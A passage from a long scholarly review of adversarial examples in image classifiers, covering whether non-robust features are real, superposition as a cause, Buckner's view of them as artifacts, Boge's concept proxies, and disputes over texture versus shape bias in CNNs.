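| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
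| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most of the weakest successful attacks on an ordinary network are bugs, while at 8/255 hardly any are. The bugs still exist at 8/255, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 may also change it by only 1/255. The attack finds features instead because it follows the slope of the loss, which training has shaped mainly around predictive features. The percentages therefore describe what a particular attack finds, not how many weaknesses a network has. Nakkiran similarly wrote that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how one looks for them.

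Sharpness-aware training provides some evidence that bugs and features are separate weaknesses. It steers the network toward weights whose loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly, which smooths out the sharp changes that Nakkiran's squares produced. At 1/255 it cuts the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it leaves the fragile features about as fragile as before. The change needed to alter what the other networks respond to has an average total size of 0.38 after both ordinary and sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

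Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to form a continuum, and they warn that the measure may fail where networks vary a lot from one training run to the next. The four comparison networks share the attacked network's design, training procedure and data, so any weakness that comes from the design or procedure will appear in all of them and count as a feature of the data. A high score therefore shows only that similar networks share the weakness, though a low score is good evidence of a quirk in one network.

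### Patterns that only some learners use

To find out whether a feature is more than a habit shared by similar networks, one can try it on learners that are trained differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared four ways of training, which they call paradigms. The first is supervised learning from labels, the method used so far. The other three use no labels during the main training:

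- In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image and different outputs for different images.
- In masked image modeling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of an image.
- In diffusion modeling, it learns to remove random noise that has been added to an image.

Li and colleagues treat a feature $g$ as a filter that keeps only part of an image's content. For each paradigm $T$, they train a network on the filtered images, add a simple linear classifier that does use labels, and measure its test accuracy, $U(g,T)$. They divide this by the accuracy $U(T)$ that the same paradigm reaches with unfiltered images, and take the lowest ratio as the feature's cross-paradigm usefulness:

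$$\min_{T}\; \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}$$

Li and colleagues made the filtered images with Ilyas and colleagues' recipe for robustified and control sets. On CIFAR-10, the worst score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the worst scores were 0.672 and 0.134. Supervised networks did much better than these worst scores with non-robust features, reaching a ratio of 0.645 on Tiny-ImageNet. Attacks also transferred well between supervised networks of three different designs but poorly between paradigms, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one paradigm and are not really useful.

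Part of the difference may come from how the images were made. In the non-robust images, only the faint perturbation matches the assigned label. Training without labels strongly favors encoding the visible photograph over the perturbation, so the linear classifier has to learn to assign the label "frog" to, say, features that accurately describe a truck. In the robust images, by contrast, the visible contents match the label.

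In the 10,000-pixel example, a pattern that predicts labels well is almost useless for guessing hidden pixels. Knowing the label would reduce a network's average squared error on those pixels only from 1.0004 to 1. A network trained to guess them could therefore ignore the faint shift in every pixel, even though the shift is present in the data.

Li and colleagues took the non-robust features in their main comparison from supervised networks, which favors supervised learners. So they also made non-robust images with networks from the other three paradigms, starting from random noise instead of photographs. The features again worked best in the paradigm they came from. Features from contrastive learning gave 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when used for contrastive learning, 18.7% for supervised learning and 10.1%, about chance, for masked image modeling. This result is stronger than the main comparison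 because the noise contains no photograph that could interfere with learning. It suggests that each way of training picks out different faint patterns.

The boundary between paradigms isn't sharp, however, because some of the failure to transfer came from details of the attack. When Li and colleagues attacked using the contrastive loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. After they removed the random alterations and an extra processing stage that contrastive learning uses, the same attack reduced accuracy to 59.8%, and one using a simpler loss reduced it to 33.2%. Attacking the classification loss itself reduced accuracy to 0.8%.

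Whether any of this makes non-robust features unreal depends on the standard used. Li and colleagues motivate theirs with backdoors, which are meaningless marks that an attacker adds to the training images of one class so that a network learns to associate the mark with the label. A backdoor mark doesn't help a network classify ordinary photographs, because nobody has added it to them, but the networks in the fixed-target experiment did much better than chance on ordinary photographs. Taking the minimum over paradigms also means that one learner is enough to give a feature a low score. Adding a fifth paradigm can lower a score but never raise it, and adding a learner that works only in black and white would bring the score for color close to zero. Usefulness to every learner seems too strict a requirement for a real regularity. The results do count against a more ambitious version of the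 data-based view, on which any good learner would find these patterns simply because they are in the photographs.

### Do "robust" images make networks robust?

Li and colleagues also retested how well training on robustified images protects a network. They used AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that is harder to resist than the one in the original experiment. Against changes of total size 0.5, a network trained on their robustified images kept 18.9% accuracy, not far below the 21.9% in the original experiment. Against changes of up to 4/255 to each number in the image, it kept 12.4%. When they compared learning paradigms, using a different source network, supervised learning kept 3.5% and contrastive learning 0.2%.

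The protection also depends on how the new network trains. Accuracy under the attack of size 0.5 was 8.2% without random alterations of the training images and 20.8% with random flips, crops and shifts in color. The filtered images were the same in both cases, so their contents cannot account for the difference.

Crawford and colleagues found that bugs were mostly not to blame for the missing protection. When they attacked a network trained on robustified images with changes of up to 8/255, only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10. They then used that network as the filter for another round of images. The resulting images looked like the random photographs they started from, as happens when the filter is an ordinary network. The network seems to have gone back to non-robust features while training on images that were supposed to lack them.

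One possible reason is that a robust and a non-robust feature can respond to the same thing. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) present evidence that at least some non-robust features indicate the same patterns in the data as robust ones. For example, a network might detect a dog's ear with a fragile feature that also responds to a faint arrangement of pixels, even though the ear itself is visible. A filter that keeps the ear can't stop a new network from learning a fragile way to detect it. Crawford and colleagues therefore argue that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset.

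This allows another explanation of the results from the relabeled training sets. A student network may have learned fragile detectors from the perturbations, and real ears in the test photographs may then have activated them. If so, the network's accuracy is still genuine, but some of the supposedly invisible patterns are ordinary visible ones.

### Superposition

A network's detectors may be fragile because it has to fit so many of them into a limited space. Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested this idea in 2022, and Gorton and Lewis (2025) develop it in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. At each layer, a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that it records each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. If the list has 20 numbers, at most 20 directions can be at right angles to one another. A network can store more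 than 20 features by letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also changes what the network reads for others.

The smallest symmetrical case has three features in a plane. Suppose a network records fur, feathers and wheels along three directions of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others:

$$v_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

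An image that contains the features with strengths $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ becomes $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + a_3v_3$. The network reads a feature by multiplying $h$ by its direction. Since the product of any two different directions is −0.5, the readout for fur is

$$v_1 \cdot h = a_1 - 0.5\,a_2 - 0.5\,a_3$$

For a picture with fur of strength 1 and nothing else, the readouts for fur, feathers and wheels are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks replace negative values with zero, which gives the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. As long as the three features rarely occur together, the network can store all of them in two numbers with almost no error.

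An attacker can make them occur together. Say the network reports fur when the readout is above 0.5, and the picture has fur of strength 0.6. Raising feathers and wheels by 0.15 each lowers the fur readout to 0.45, so the network no longer reports fur, although the fur has not changed. If the three directions were at right angles, feathers and wheels could not affect the fur readout at all. (A network that only picked the largest of the three readouts would be safe here, because each readout equals 1.5 times the feature's own strength minus half the total, so their order never changes. Less regular arrangements don't have this protection.)

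With more features, the individual changes can be much smaller. If 100 directions are spread evenly through 20 dimensions, two of them typically have an overlap of about 0.2, either positive or negative. Changing each of the other 99 features by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with the target feature, moves the target's readout by about 1, enough to switch it on or off. This works even if the other features have nothing to do with the label.

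Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks trained to compress 100 numbers into 20 and then restore them. They could measure superposition exactly in these networks, and could control it because a network packs more features together when each is active less often. The damage from a small, well-chosen change to the input increased with superposition, except for a dip where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Training the networks adversarially to make them robust in turn reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

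In a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network. They took ResNet18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes, and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few directions out of a large learned set. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated about 126 of the learned directions on average, and images from a strong attack activated about 351. The one-step attack that turned the panda into a gibbon raised the average only to 128.

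Ilyas and colleagues' account would also predict the result for robust networks. Adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, and with fewer features to store it needs less superposition, whatever made it vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that superposition could be one of several causes and that they cannot measure how much it contributes in real networks, though they suspect it is the main one.

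### Packed features and patterns in the data

Superposition may explain adversarial examples, but it is less clear why separately trained networks have the same weaknesses. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that correlations in the data determine how networks pack their features. They trained small networks with fewer internal numbers than classes to pick the class with the most evidence in its favor. When the inputs were independent, networks with different starting weights arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When the inputs for some pairs of classes tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. When networks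 had as many internal numbers as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

This account can explain much more of an attack in some image classifiers than in others. Stevinson and colleagues used the last layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class toward another should affect all the remaining classes, then compared the predictions with real attacks on CIFAR-10. When they compressed the ten classes into two numbers, the correlation was 0.89, but the network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 58.7%. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16 and accuracy rose to 89.3%. In networks without deliberate compression, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how strongly training pushed the weights toward zero, which reduces the number of dimensions a network uses. These figures concern only the last layer, so interference earlier in the network may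 explain more.

The packing was also similar from one training run to the next, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 in the same CIFAR-10 networks. This makes a high score on Crawford and colleagues' measure harder to interpret. If five networks pack their features the same way, an attack that exploits the packing will affect all five and look like a change to a feature of the data. The packing does result from correlations in the data, but the attack need not contain any faint pattern that normally accompanies the new label.

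Superposition does not yet explain the relabeling experiments either. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a student can learn from adversarial examples because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this. A student that starts from random weights has no features in superposition at first. For their suggestion to be right, the student would have to develop features arranged like the teacher's while training on images whose visible contents contradict their labels.

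Superposition cannot fully replace the data-based account, because a network can be vulnerable without it. A classifier that only averages 10,000 pixels stores one feature in one number, so no other feature can interfere with it. It still fails under attack, because the pattern it relies on is faint. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and they present it as an addition to data-based explanations. But they disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about what makes a feature fragile. In their view, the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile in one that does not.

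## The case that they are artifacts

If the same feature can be fragile in one network and robust in another, its fragility comes partly from how a network processes images. Buckner had already argued in 2020 that the debate about adversarial examples lacked a category for patterns with such a mixed origin. Some researchers took the patterns for noise, or accidents of one training set, while others took them for signal, or real properties of the things in the photographs. Buckner added a third possibility, the artifact, which is a term from signal processing for a pattern that arises when a method of observing or processing interacts with its input. An artifact is systematic, so it often helps with prediction, but it may not be a property of the thing observed.

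Networks trained on the relabeled training sets labeled new photographs far better than chance, which is good evidence that the imperceptible features aren't just noise. But this result can't show whether the features are signal or artifact, because artifacts can be predictive too. The teacher and the student in those experiments were both neural networks, so they might produce the same artifact from the same photographs.

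### A lens flare and a forest path

A photograph taken toward the sun often has bright rings or streaks across it, called lens flares. They carry information about the light source's position and strength. But the flares were not in the scene, and a different lens would have produced different ones. People rarely mistake flares for part of the scene because they know what causes them.

Buckner's next example comes from his own life. During a research fellowship in Germany, he often cycled through a forest where sunlight flickered between the trees. The flicker set off a visual migraine aura, a jagged, shimmering arc that spreads across the field of view over half an hour or more. He had no visual migraines anywhere else during his stay, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was riding through that forest on a sunny day. Nobody would call the aura a property of the forest, although it depended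 on a real one, the way the trees broke up the light.

The example also suggests how an attack could exploit an artifact. A flickering lamp in an office might set off the same aura, and anyone who relied on Buckner's record would conclude that he was in the forest. If non-robust features are artifacts, an adversarial perturbation likewise sets off the response that real gibbons normally set off in the network, even though the image contains no gibbon.

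### The Gibbs overshoot

The example closest to machine learning comes from mathematics. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves of different frequencies, in what they call a Fourier series. Take a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, stays there for a while, drops back to −1, and keeps repeating. If the signal equals 1 while $x$ runs from 0 to $\pi$, the sum of the first $n$ waves is

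$$S_n(x) = \frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

More waves fit the flat stretches better, but just after the jump the sum always rises above 1. Its first peak is at $x = \pi/(2n)$. Writing $u_k$ for $(2k-1)\pi/(2n)$, the height of that peak is

$$S_n\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2n}\right) = \frac{2}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin u_k}{u_k}\cdot\frac{\pi}{n}$$

The sum on the right adds up the areas of $n$ strips, each $\pi/n$ wide, under the curve $\sin u/u$ between 0 and $\pi$. As $n$ grows, the sum approaches the area under the curve, about 1.852, so the peak approaches $1.852 \times 2/\pi$, or about 1.179. Since the jump has a size of 2, the overshoot settles at about 9% of the jump, which is known as the Gibbs phenomenon.

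Buckner illustrates the overshoot with 5 waves and with 125. Its peak is 1.182 with 5 waves and 1.179 with 125, so adding 120 waves barely lowers it. But the peak moves closer to the jump, from a tenth of the way along the flat stretch to one 250th. With more waves, the overshoot can therefore be used to locate the jump more precisely, even though its error in the signal's value stays almost the same.

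The signal itself never exceeds 1, so the overshoot comes from the way the waves are combined. Giving the higher-frequency waves gradually less weight removes it completely but makes the approximate jump less steep.

### Artifacts inside networks

Buckner calls it possible, "perhaps even likely", that the last layers of a classifier contain predictive artifacts of this kind, though he doesn't claim to have found one there. His evidence comes from networks that generate images, whose early versions often covered their pictures with a faint checkerboard. In 2016, Augustus Odena, Vincent Dumoulin and Chris Olah traced the pattern to the way these networks build a large image out of overlapping patches. If the patches are three pixels wide and the network places one every two pixels, every other pixel along each row lies under two patches instead of one. Once researchers knew the cause, they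 could predict the checkerboard and mostly prevent it.

Superposition, which researchers studied in detail only after Buckner wrote, is a good candidate for a source of artifacts in classifiers. In the network that stores fur, feathers and wheels in two numbers, a picture with only fur gives a negative raw readout for feathers. This negative readout has some predictive value, since it appears only when fur or wheels are present, but it is wrong as a measurement of feathers, because the picture has none and the correct value is zero. Like the overshoot, it occurs because the representation has fewer parts than it needs to be exact.

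Not all fragile features are artifacts. The network that averages 10,000 pixels relies on a faint shift that anyone can find without training a network.

### Colors that people cannot see

Buckner gives equal weight to the opposite mistake of dismissing a real pattern because people can't recognize it. Most people have three kinds of color-detecting cells in their eyes, while many birds have four, so plumage that looks dull to a person can look vivid to another bird. A biologist who ignored this difference might never understand why a mating display works. Non-robust features could likewise be real but available only to what Buckner calls "alien" perception.

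An instrument can measure how much light plumage reflects at each wavelength, and the result doesn't depend on whether a bird or a person is looking. Researchers often have no comparable independent check for non-robust features in photographs, because they know most of these features only through the networks that use them.

Buckner also expects such features to matter in the sciences. His main example is protein folding, where the network AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins much better than earlier models that scientists could understand. Networks may do this with "interaction fingerprints", patterns spread along the whole chain of a protein. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that people can't understand these fingerprints, and asks whether biologists should rely on them. He answers that it depends on whether the fingerprints are artifacts and, if so, whether anyone understands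 their origin. The Doppler effect shows that an understood artifact can be useful. A passing train's horn seems to drop in pitch although the horn hasn't changed, but weather forecasters use the same shift in frequency to measure how fast a storm is approaching.

### Does it depend on what one wants to know?

Artifacts are hard to define. Engineers often use the word for unwanted patterns that processing introduces, but whether a pattern is unwanted depends on what people are doing. The director J. J. Abrams filled his *Star Trek* film with lens flares, 721 by one fan's count, to suggest a future too bright to fit in the frame. Buckner concludes that those flares are not artifacts, because Abrams intended them.

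Buckner's scientific example is a recording of a heartbeat approximated with a Fourier series. The approximation overshoots where the voltage changes suddenly, and he thinks a researcher may welcome these overshoots because they help locate the phases of each beat. But an engineer who used the curve's peak voltage to calibrate a pacemaker could make a serious mistake, because the overshoot makes that peak inaccurate.

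Whether a pattern is an artifact depends on more than what people want, so there is more to discover about non-robust features than our own preferences. The researcher and the engineer can both accept that the voltage jumps close to the overshoot, that it never reaches the height of the peak, and that the peak comes from the sum of waves. Their purposes determine which question they ask, but the heart and the mathematics determine whether the overshoot gives the right answer. The same is true of Abrams's flares, some of which he reportedly added by computer. A viewer who inferred the position of a lamp on the set from one of those would be wrong, whatever the director intended.

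Defining artifacts by their origin alone doesn't work either, because it includes too much. Every feature in a network results from an interaction between an image and a method of processing, but so does every color a person sees. If dependence on the observer were enough, green would be an artifact too. Buckner mentions a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. The same light reached their eyes, but their visual systems corrected differently for the lighting in the scene.

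A more workable approach is to ask what someone infers from a feature. Someone who sees the overshoot can correctly infer that there is a jump nearby, but would be wrong to infer that the signal reaches 1.18. The same distinction might apply to a classifier, where a non-robust feature could support the conclusion that a photograph probably shows a frog without supporting the conclusion that it contains something frogs have. Networks' accuracy on held-out photographs is evidence only about the first conclusion.

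Buckner goes further and says that for most adversarial examples there is no fact about what they really depict, since they are artificially made. That is plausible for patterns that a computer generates from scratch. It is less plausible for the panda image, which began as a photograph of a panda, because slightly altering the pixels doesn't change that origin.

### Ensembles and containments

The first of Buckner's proposals is to classify the features that networks use and find out what produces each kind. He starts with two kinds that Goh had described, called ensembles and containments. Goh studied linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. If $a$ is the list of weights and $\varepsilon$ the size of the attack, a linear feature's usefulness under attack is

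$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,f(x)\,\right] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term on the right is the feature's usefulness without an attack, and the second is how much an attacker can reduce it. The numerator measures how far a change of size 1 can move the weighted sum, and the denominator measures how much the sum normally varies from image to image. A feature is fragile if a small attack can move it further than it normally varies between images.

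Goh applied this formula to photographs of trucks and frogs. He split the images into patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail, and treated each pattern as a feature. The fine-detail patterns were less useful and less robust. He found no single pattern that was both clearly useful and fragile, so he constructed such features by combining patterns.

An ensemble adds up many fragile features that each carry very little information about the label. For example, the average of 10,000 pixels is about 45 times as useful as a single pixel, but the attack still reverses it.

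In both the preprint and the journal version, Buckner writes that an ensemble combines non-robust, non-useful features into a useful and *robust* one, but in Goh's comment the result is useful and non-robust. (The features being combined can't be completely useless either, because if each has an average product of zero with the label, so does their sum.) The difference matters because Buckner suggests that a mature science might want to keep ensembles. Ensembles as he describes them would survive an attack, whereas Goh's are the sort of feature that an attack reverses. Buckner's suggestion can still be right where nobody is tampering with the data, since the pixel average is very accurate on untouched images and nothing about it is an artifact.

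Goh raised containments, which mix a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one, as a problem for the definitions. Suppose a bright pixel matches the label 90% of the time, which makes its usefulness 0.8, and an attacker can reduce this by only 0.04. It is then mixed in equal parts with a pure-noise measurement that the attacker can shift by four standard deviations. After rescaling, the mixture has a usefulness of 0.57, all of it from the robust pixel, but the attack lowers this to −2.29.

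Buckner describes containments correctly and regards them as unwanted artifacts, since one could always replace a containment with a more reliable feature that predicts at least as well. But containments differ from his own examples, such as a lens flare, which can reveal a lamp outside the frame that nothing else in the photograph may show. A containment has no information that its robust ingredient lacks.

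The fixed-target experiment can distinguish the two kinds, but Goh notes that no concise definition separates them and leaves finding one as an open problem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that fragile and robust features overlap, which makes sorting them even harder. Buckner takes "non-robust" to mean incomprehensible to people, but people might see the pattern behind a fragile feature clearly without understanding how the network detects it.

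### Agreement and intervention

Buckner takes his next proposal, triangulation, from sociology. Because no single kind of survey is fully trustworthy, sociologists ask the same question in several ways and put more trust in an answer that keeps coming back. Machine learning researchers could similarly train many kinds of network on the same data, and a feature that all the networks find would be less likely to be an artifact of one of them. Li and colleagues' comparison of four learning paradigms is a test of this sort.

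Triangulation works only if the methods differ in whatever might produce the artifact. Engineers who used 5, 25 and 125 waves would all find an overshoot of about 9%, but their agreement wouldn't show that the overshoot was real, because they all combined the waves in the same way. Buckner recognizes that researchers don't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features. Stevinson and colleagues found separately trained networks that pack their features alike, and agreement among such networks could mislead researchers in the same way. Disagreement doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact either, since a bird can see real patterns in plumage that a person can't.

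Buckner ends the preprint and the journal version with different proposals. In the preprint, he suggests asking whether changing a feature changes anything else, an idea he traces to Plato. Taking migraine medication would stop the aura but leave the forest unchanged, which counts against the aura being a property of the forest. If biologists could produce a chosen protein shape by altering an interaction fingerprint, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint is more than an artifact.

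This test suits proteins better than photographs. Retouching a dog's ears in a photograph doesn't change the dog, and a living dog with cropped ears is still a dog. Yet the ears are real and help people recognize it. Visible features would therefore fail a strict version of the test along with invisible ones. Buckner acknowledges that the test may be too strong a requirement, and that some sciences might settle for patterns that hold across many situations.

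The journal version drops this test. It proposes instead that scientists judge explanations by several criteria, including precision, factual accuracy, fit with established theory, how little they depend on background conditions, and how intuitive people find them. Buckner thinks that an unintuitive explanation could sometimes make up for that weakness by doing well on other criteria. These criteria help a scientist decide whether to use a feature, but they don't determine whether it is an artifact, and he expects that even artifacts would sometimes be worth using.

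### Concepts or stand-ins for concepts

In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) argues that current networks have only functional concept proxies, not concepts. A concept, as he uses the word, can combine with other concepts in new situations and grow richer as its owner learns more. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept within a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. He therefore rejects the idea, suggested by talk of alien perception, that networks have concepts people lack.

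Boge's main example is a picture-generating network that David Bau and colleagues analyzed in 2018. They found internal units that corresponded to trees, and as they switched off more of these, the pictures contained fewer trees. So the units played the role that a concept of a tree would play in that task. Other units produced vertical bars or grayish-violet smudges, and switching those off made the pictures better. A person who understands what a bed is would not think a violet smudge belongs in a bedroom. Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between pixels without having any concept of a bed.

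Switching off units is an intervention that shows which part of the network produces the smudge, but it doesn't show that the smudge is an artifact in Buckner's sense. Boge concedes that such smudges, hidden under other patterns, might typically accompany beds in real photographs. The network would then have copied a real regularity and made it visible.

Boge compares adversarial examples to a wanted man getting past a police officer by putting on a tiny amount of make-up. Nobody would explain the officer's mistake by saying the officer had alien concepts. This is a fair reason not to credit classifiers with alien concepts, but a weaker reason to doubt that the features are real. A dab of ultraviolet paint that people can't see might change how attractive a bird looks to a potential mate, but that wouldn't mean the mate's color vision was defective. Whether a small change should matter depends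 on what the observer can detect, and Boge's comparison assumes a human observer.

In 2021, Buckner suggested that tests of networks may be biased against them. For instance, a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't give a more qualified answer. Boge replies that this fits only some adversarial examples and doesn't explain why a few randomly placed pixels, or simulated snow, can make a network fail on an object that people still recognize easily.

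Boge nevertheless agrees with Buckner that networks may succeed in science by using features no person understands. He calls this the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from his trainer. An Actually Smart Hans would be a network that relies on features that generalize but for which people have no concept. Buckner presents this mainly as an opportunity, but Boge sees it as a problem because scientists want to understand their subject as well as predict it, and they can't learn concepts from a network that has no real ones.

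Boge and Mosig contrast explaining how a model works with using it to explore the structure of the data in *Put it to the Test*. Boge describes an experiment that did both. A network called SciNet learned to compress data about a swinging pendulum into three internal numbers and use them to predict its position. One number matched the pendulum's damping and another its spring constant, while the third barely changed. Researchers could interpret the numbers because they already knew which two constants govern a pendulum and could plot the network's activity against them.

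Particle physicists have used a different method to find out what a network relies on, adjusting simulated data so that the mass of a hypothetical particle no longer distinguished the events of interest from the rest. In one of their two models, the network then did no better than chance. In the other, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which particles scattered. Here too, they knew in advance which quantities to test. Where nobody knows the relevant quantities, a value inside the network that tracks an undiscovered property could look just like one that tracks a quirk of the simulation.

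## Texture, background and other visible shortcuts

Texture and background are easier to study than imperceptible features because researchers can name them and edit them out of a photograph. On one view, shortcuts such as the grass around cows are real regularities, but they hold over a narrower range of cases than the label covers.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify decision rules by the images on which they work.

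| Kind of rule | Training images | New images from the same source | Images from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended | works | works | works |

Their example is a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore succeed by using shape, by counting white pixels or by checking the position. (Answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel would be an uninformative rule, because every picture contains some.)

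The network labeled new pictures with the same layout correctly, but it did no better than chance on pictures where position no longer indicated the label. It had learned the position rule. All three rules give the same label for every training picture, so the training pictures didn't favor shape. An ordinary held-out test doesn't distinguish the rules either.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Photographs contain many cues, which usually point to the same class. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images whose shape and texture point to different classes, to find out which cues networks follow. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters at every position in an image. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

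The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They drew these from 16 categories and used only pictures that all four networks in their main test labeled correctly. They then combined the pictures into 1,280 new images with a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of the new images had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

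Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 category icons. Their instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. For people and networks alike, the researchers calculated

$$\text{shape share} = \frac{\text{answers that match the shape}}{\text{answers that match the shape or the texture}}$$

The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The share was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A standard ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

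The networks' preference for texture might have come from their design or from their training photographs. To separate the two, the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape share of 81%. Since the design was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

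The two networks also differed in how far their rules carried. The researchers counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The network trained on ordinary photographs was right on 92.9% of new photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. The network trained on repainted images was right on 79.0% of new repainted images and 82.6% of ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on ordinary photographs at that stage of the experiment.^

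However, its starting weights came from earlier training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which probably helped it there. The repainted images also have far more varied surfaces, and that variety can make a network more robust even if it doesn't use shape more.

### Does the test measure texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this experiment. The "texture" in the images often included colors and pieces of outline. The program spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the picture than the shape did. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them toward shape.

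A network's measured shape preference depends a good deal on the image background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a test in which the conflicting texture appeared only inside the object's outline. Without any change to the networks themselves, this raised the measured shape preference of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had raised it on the original test.

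Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up smaller parts, such as a wheel or an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed color by converting the picture to gray. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

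| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT, trained with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. The claim about texture bias is well supported, at least as it applies to the networks' design, since the same ResNet-50 kept more than twice as much of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 pictures with modern training.

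But the table doesn't show that the older networks used texture the way people do. When the texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy, while people lost about a fiftieth of theirs. Smoothing also reduced the network's accuracy slightly more than the 3-by-3 shuffle did.

The two kinds of test can also disagree without either being wrong. A network could be able to identify every object from its shape alone or its texture alone, but rely on texture when the two conflict. Removing either cue would leave its accuracy at 100%, yet its shape share would be zero. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and such pictures probably contain several good cues. Part of the dispute is also about what the word "texture" means. A picture of many bottles counts as a texture in the 2018 experiment, but each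 bottle in it has a local shape.

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling adds block-like patterns to images, and that some modern training methods alter images in similar ways. Networks trained with those methods may cope better with shuffled images partly for that reason.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to the shape share itself because it doesn't measure how often a network recognizes anything. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape share, 80%, as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. This matters in practice because CNNs do badly on the 2018 images. Choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time on average. When only the preselected categories counted, the figures were 20% and 30%. The shape share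 calculated from those averages is 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same images.

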